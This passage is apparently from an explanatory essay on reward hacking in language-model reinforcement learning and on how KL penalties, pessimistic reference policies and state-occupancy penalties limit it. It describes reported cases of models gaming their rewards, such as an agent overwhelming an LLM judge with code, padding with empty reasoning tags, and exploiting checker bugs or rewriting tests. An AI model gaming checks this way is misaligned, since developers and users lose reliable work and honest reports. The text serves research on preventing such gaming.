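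GPT-3.5 compared the resulting transcripts with those of the untrained model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first teacher in each row won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 10 nats against untrained model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Budget of 20 nats against untrained model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| Budget of 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

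A budget of 10 nats allows the policy to reliably do something that the reference policy does in about one in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from the people Mixtral imitates than it is from Mixtral. Nobody checked the data, so this is a guess, but it is plausible because language models readily continue simple repetitive patterns.

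The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence probably did maximize this reward, but it is simple for reasons other than being optimal, so the result does not test the claim that high-reward strategies tend to have short descriptions. The reward was also crude, and developers would normally notice and fix one that gives half marks to an empty reply. Cohen and colleagues call the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

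They conclude that developers should consider the total KL divergence of an episode, not the amount per token. A limit of 20 nats over 256 tokens looks tight because it averages 0.08 nats per token. When they doubled the length of the episode and kept the total limit the same, the average per token halved. The share of silent turns stayed about the same with 10 nats, and with 20 nats it rose, because more of the conversation came after the switch. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens with a limit of 0.08 nats per token could diverge by about 800 nats in total, enough to begin almost any course of action and stay on it.

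### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. If three plausible models of the clerk put the chance of a deletion at 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and zero, their average leaves a deletion possible, but the pessimistic policy gives it zero probability. This is the worst-case rule for ensembles, applied to the reference policy instead of the reward. As long as the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds the person's own, so a policy within 10 nats of this reference is also within 10 nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

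The lowest probabilities add up to less than one wherever the hypotheses disagree. With the remaining probability, the system stops and asks a person for help. In theory it asks less and less often as it learns, but someone has to be available to answer. A larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible hypothesis.

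*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* acknowledges that its remedy also limits what the system can achieve. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper, one reader says the plan works until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another says he would happily reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps he would not have taken. A pessimistic reference would forbid those steps, and so would any strong penalty for unfamiliar conduct. The second reader would rather rely on the reward generalizing to new situations. That is reasonable for chess, where the reward is exact, but much less so for a reward fitted to human comparisons.

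### Similar actions, different states

Unlike a language model that writes one answer, an agent that acts over many steps changes the situation it faces next, so small changes in its actions can lead it to new states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulator for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health, but the learned reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each choice was close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

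Suppose a reference policy's doses vary around the right amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a new policy gives 0.1 units less on average. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats per dose, or 2 nats over a treatment of 400 doses. By then the shortfall averages 40 units, and a shortfall at least that large would occur by chance under the reference policy about one time in 44. A limit on the average divergence per decision would not catch this drift, just as a limit per token does not catch the silent teacher, because neither adds up the divergence over all the steps.

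Laidlaw and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the states that two policies visit. They compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, the same state-and-action frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues used for their stopping rule.

They call a learned reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025), a talk on the paper, uses the reference policy to represent the behaviour that the designer had in mind or that supplied the data. For example, average vehicle speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But a system that controlled a few cars and maximized average speed blocked a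 motorway's entrance ramp, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp never got anywhere.

This definition is lenient. In the earlier example with squared harm, a policy past the peak is not hacking until its true reward drops below the starting level. But the definition does identify when the designers would have done better to leave the policy alone.

Suppose the correlation is r, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

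gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. To see why, subtract r times the true reward from the learned reward. Under the reference policy, what remains has a variance of 1 − r². No policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ², which limits how much of the gain can come from this remainder. The rest of the gain must come from true reward.

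With r = 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, the learned reward can rise by at most 1. If it rises by 0.9, true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. If it rises by only 0.5, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any improvement. The bound holds whatever the shape of the error and however it depends on true reward, so it covers shared mistakes that an ensemble would miss. But using the bound requires knowing r, which means sampling the true reward at least once. In some cases, a policy could improve both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so the method may keep developers from an available improvement.

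Occupancy measures are harder to compare than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures. They tested this in the insulin and traffic simulators, a pandemic simulator whose learned reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but also earns reward for standing where every tomato looks watered. They also tested it on ordinary RLHF, with a larger reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

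| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | χ² over states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

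Without a penalty, the policy ended up worse than the reference policy in every environment. The usual KL penalty prevented almost all of that damage, but in the pandemic and insulin simulators it did so by holding the policy at about the reference policy's level, so the training achieved nothing. In the traffic and insulin simulators, training with the penalty over states closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it closed only 11 per cent.

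The case for comparing states is stronger than the case for χ². A KL penalty over states and actions also beat KL over actions in all four simulated environments, and for the pandemic a KL penalty over states alone had the best median of any method. In RLHF, distance over states and actions is the same as distance over actions because each answer is a single action. In that setting χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is within the spread of the KL runs. Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat a KL penalty over states, for the same reason they can defeat one over responses. The table shows the best penalty coefficient for each method, which developers can find only by measuring true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the penalties over states and the χ² penalties worked across a wider range of coefficients, which would matter more in practice than the best score.

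They expect the difference to grow as developers train language models to hold long conversations and use tools. A coding agent can make a change to one setting that the reference policy might also have made, and then work for hours in a system that the reference policy would seldom have reached.

### Habits and norms

The mover who walks around the vase has habits that formed under norms other people enforce, and the reference policy imitates people who mostly follow such norms. If people seldom destroy other people's records, a good imitation seldom does either, and a policy that often destroys them then incurs a large KL penalty. This protection explains much of what the KL penalty achieves in the table above.

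But the reference policy represents these norms only as frequencies. A clerk who has never sung at his desk or stolen from the till might sing for a small bet but refuse to steal for any amount of money. If singing and stealing are equally rare under the reference policy, they incur the same penalty, and the same reward margin overcomes it. Behavior that is a thousand times rarer needs a margin only 6.9β larger.

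Repetition also has opposite effects on human disapproval and the KL penalty. A teacher who ignored a pupil once might be forgiven, but by the tenth time the pupil's parents would have complained. For the silent teacher in the experiment, the first silences used most of the KL budget and later ones added little to the penalty, because the reference policy predicts more of whatever the transcript already contains. People can also slide into misconduct when everyone around them has become used to it, but somebody outside the group usually still objects, and the KL penalty has no equivalent outside check.

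New situations are harder to judge. A worker who meets something unprecedented can consider what his colleagues would think or ask his manager, and Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic reference is designed to do the equivalent of asking the manager. They prove that a purely predictive imitator leaves room for almost any simple behaviour in new situations. One LessWrong commenter doubts that this weakness is special to imitation. He argues that if developers can reasonably extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend normal behaviour to it too, though he adds that normal behaviour is not always safe. Language models often apply familiar standards to cases that no text describes, but the Mixtral result is slight evidence that they may not do so after training has searched for the exceptions.

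For some of the conduct that developers most want to prevent, there is no human norm for a model to imitate. Knowing that others would call it cheating restrains a worker from falsifying his figures, even when he could get away with it. But nobody has ever needed a rule against ending every paragraph with a phrase that a particular reward model overrates. The reference policy seldom does this only because people have had no reason to. If it does so once in a million responses and β = 0.1, an extra 1.4 points of reward is enough for the trained policy to do it about half the time.

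## How strongly current training pushes on the reward

Many recipes for reasoning models published since early 2025 set the KL penalty to zero, which removes any limit it could place on gaming. Others set it so low that the trained policy can move very far from the reference policy.

The KL penalty was standard in early work on learning from human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to keep a summarizing model close to its starting point, and some other early projects adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at a target. Eisenstein's dialogue experiments, described earlier, worked best with β at 0.05 or 0.1.

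### Penalties in published recipes

Many reasoning recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes GRPO with a KL penalty. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way, the developers set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. They explain that the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

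With β at 0.001, one point of reward offsets 1,000 nats of KL divergence. The silent teacher in Cohen's experiment had a KL budget of 20 nats. GRPO usually strengthens the incentive by dividing rewards by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this widens the gap between them to at least 2 points, and to 4.1 points when only one answer in 16 is right. The incentive is therefore strongest when success is rare, even if the one answer scored as right is an exploit.

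By the rule for resets given earlier, 20 rounds at β = 0.001 are equivalent to a single penalty of β = 0.00005, though real training departs from that rule. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did better than a fixed penalty in three of four summarization set-ups, raising one model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. In their instruction-following tests, resets did slightly better for the smallest model and worse for the largest.

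Other developers dropped the penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it as unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, gives a similar reason and adds that keeping a copy of the reference model takes more computation than it is worth. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because the two GPUs used for training could not hold both the model and the reference model in memory.

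*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, lists four projects that performed well without the KL penalty and two that reported substantial improvements with it. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

The fact that the policy diverges anyway is a poor reason to think the penalty unnecessary for preventing gaming. A large divergence is expected with a coefficient of 0.001, and it doesn't show whether the new behaviour is good. A more convincing reason to drop the penalty is that developers then don't have to run a second model. They save compute by strengthening the incentive, whereas an employer saves money by weakening it with a smaller bonus.

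None of these recipes shows how hard OpenAI, Anthropic or Google push their strongest closed models toward reward. *DAPO* says that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model and DeepSeek's report both conceal key training details. Without the KL coefficient, the reward scale and the length of training, outsiders can't work out how strong the incentive is.

### Limits on each step

Recipes without a KL penalty usually still limit how much the policy changes at each step. PPO and GRPO do this by *clipping*. Once a token is, say, 1.2 times as probable as it was under the policy that generated the current batch, raising its probability further adds nothing to the training objective in that step. *DAPO* raises this upper limit to 1.28, because a limit of 1.2 lets a token's probability rise only from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent, which makes it hard to learn unusual reasoning steps. Mistral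 used limits between 1.26 and 1.28.

Each new batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit moves with the policy and doesn't restrict the total change over training. A token with a probability of one in a million could become almost certain in 56 steps if its probability grew by a factor of 1.28 per step. The limit also applies to each token separately. If 100 tokens in a response each become 1.28 times as probable, the whole response becomes about 50 billion times as probable in a single step.

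Some recipes also use the term "KL penalty" for a limit on divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with a version of GRPO that has this kind of penalty, since the model learns from scratch and has no separate reference. The penalty's β of 0.04 is 40 times DeepSeek's 0.001, but it could not have held the policy near a trusted starting point. It did stabilize training, because removing it made GRPO's error grow during training when the reward came only at the end of a task.

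### What a weak push costs

An employer who ties pay only weakly to performance gets less output than a strong bonus would have produced. The corresponding loss in training is lower capability, and a few studies have measured it by training the same model with and without a KL penalty. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on math problems. The GSM8K results come from the grade-school experiments of Ackermann and colleagues described earlier, and the Qwen3 result comes from *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a paper on making reasoning models more concise.

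| Model and reward | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B on GSM8K, fixed rules | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B on GSM8K, fixed rules | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, average of five test sets | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B on GSM8K, language model as judge | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B on GSM8K, language model as judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The economic theory predicts this pattern, in which restraint reduces capability somewhat when fixed rules check the answer and helps when the policy can fool its judge. But the evidence is thin, because the smaller model's results with the judge varied by several points between runs and the 1.5B results on GSM8K appear to come from single runs.

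Other comparisons also find drawbacks to the KL penalty. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-stage run on a 7-billion-parameter model with β at 0.001. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back until its KL divergence was close to zero, and its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, stopped improving much. The developers then set β to zero for all their released models. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports better results and longer responses with β at 0.0001 than at 0.001. *iGRPO* (2026) reports only marginal gains from several small coefficients and recommends zero because it is simpler.

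The length of the responses may explain Skywork's result, which seems odd if one point of reward outweighs 1,000 nats. A policy that diverges by 0.1 nats per token accumulates 1,000 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens, so a coefficient that hardly affects a short answer can have a large effect on a long chain of reasoning. The effect also depends on how developers apply the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the training loss. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that PPO therefore penalizes the total divergence of a response, which may discourage long ones. However, Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting total divergence.

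A KL penalty can improve capability as well as reduce it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that without the penalty, reasoning improved faster at first but then declined, which the paper attributes to forgetting. With the penalty, reasoning improved more slowly but steadily, and the model did consistently better on general benchmarks. By contrast, *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reported that a KL penalty did not prevent collapse in its search agents, and followed *DAPO* in setting the coefficient to zero.

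In one case, any push on the reward seems to have been too strong. *Where to Look* (2026) tests whether models can find a target viewpoint by exploring a scene. The model succeeded 24.8 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, but only 15.0 per cent after GRPO with β at 0.05 and 9.4 per cent with β at 0.01. This resembles the earlier example with proportional harm, where a weaker incentive only reduces the loss and no incentive is best. The two runs don't show whether the reward was at fault or the training failed for another reason.

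### Reward hacking in reported training runs

Developers have published several recent cases of reward hacking, but rarely with enough detail to tell what a KL penalty did or could have done. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when the developers trained a model on a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. They had trained the reward model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens but used it to score responses of any length, so the policy may have reached responses unlike anything the reward model had seen. The account of the failure does not give the KL coefficient for that run.

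*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent hacked the reward when the benchmark's developers used their own checker to train it. The agent learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and led it to accept wrong answers. After the developers added a style check, further training produced no more hacking of this kind. The paper gives no rates and does not mention a KL penalty when describing the exploit.

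In the visual-spatial experiments, some responses left the space for reasoning empty and gave only an answer. The developers then rewarded length, and some later responses earned that reward by repeating the empty reasoning tags. The penalty coefficient of 0.0001 that stopped training from collapsing may or may not have been in use at the time, but a penalty that small would have done little to discourage a trick the model could produce so easily.

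Other failures look more like the teacher's neglected essays than like cheating, because the quality that suffered was one the reward did not measure. Mistral's researchers found that early models, trained on mathematics and code, often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response, and DeepSeek's researchers saw a similar drift in a 7-billion-parameter model. Both teams began measuring and rewarding consistent language, a response that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would allow, rather than weakening the incentive. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. DeepSeek's language reward kept the language consistent, and the model scored about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

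This remedy works only for qualities that someone has noticed and can measure. *Magistral* reports no general decline in unrewarded skills, which is somewhat reassuring. After reinforcement learning on text alone, without a KL penalty, the model was at least as good as before at understanding images, following instructions and calling software functions. But *APO*'s results show that this isn't guaranteed.

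### Rewards checked by tests

Developers who drop the KL penalty can argue that their reward does not need one. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one, or runs code against tests, is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. *DAPO* uses the accuracy of the final answer as the reward because reward models are prone to hacking. Its developers also rewrote their problems so that every answer is a whole number, which removes errors in reading formulas. Mistral filtered 699,000 mathematics problems down to 38,000, discarding problems where most sampled answers agreed with one another but not with the official solution. In economic terms, these developers improved the performance measure and then strengthened the incentive tied to it.

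The results partly support the reply. The model in *DAPO* scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained with a KL penalty, scored 47 per cent. But the two recipes differ in many other ways, and *DAPO* does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

The exponential formula gives a more precise reason why a pass-or-fail reward may need less restraint. Every passing answer earns the same reward, so training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. The ratio of honest solutions to exploits among passing answers therefore stays the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem honestly one time in ten and tricks the checker one time in 100,000. After training, about one passing answer in 10,000 is a trick. On a harder problem, which the policy solves honestly one time in a million and tricks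 the checker on one time in 1,000, about 99.9% of passing answers are tricks.

At the optimum, a stronger push on the reward makes both honest solutions and tricks more common, so accuracy on each problem cannot fall as long as the checker never rejects a right answer. A weaker incentive would make both less common, but it would still be worthwhile if a trick does more damage than an open failure, for instance if an agent rewrites the tests it cannot pass. Real training may also favour tricks more than the optimum does. One network answers all the problems, so a trick it learns on hard problems can spread to ones it could have solved.

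The effect of checker errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. If a checker reverses its verdict at random 10 per cent of the time, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which is the same as raising β by a quarter, but the reward still favors right answers. If the checker instead always accepts one kind of wrong answer, training can make that answer common, even if it was so rare at the start that the measured error rate was almost zero. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites recent work by researchers who argue that noisy checkers are tolerable and by others who find that systematic errors affect training in ways the error rate doesn't predict.

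*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied systematic errors by putting realistic bugs into checkers for mathematics, code and calls to software tools, then searching for answers that would exploit them. Simple search, small-scale reinforcement learning and repeated querying of the checker all found answers that earned high rewards but were mostly incorrect. These controlled experiments do not show how often training a large language model would find the same bugs. The paper recommends *fuzzing* the checker before training, which means feeding it many odd inputs to see what it wrongly accepts.

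A correct checker may also measure too little. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that a test of the final answer gives the same score to a sound proof and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. That difference would matter to users who rely on the reasoning.

Ackermann and colleagues found a milder problem with a rule-based reward on MATH, a set of competition problems. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7 to 15.2 per cent in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 per cent by step 1,000. Its accuracy on the easiest fifth kept improving slightly. They call this a form of reward hacking, but the term seems too strong for a drop of about one percentage point, especially since the policy gets no extra reward for neglecting hard questions.

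Marklund and colleagues' argument about catastrophe also covers tests, and their example of a coding agent includes a reward for the number of unit tests passed. They contrast rewards for outcomes, such as this one, with rewards that judge the agent's actions directly, as in training a system to imitate people. They acknowledge that developers want to reward outcomes because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. If a KL penalty keeps a policy close to human behaviour, it will limit performance most on the tasks where developers hope for the most from AI.
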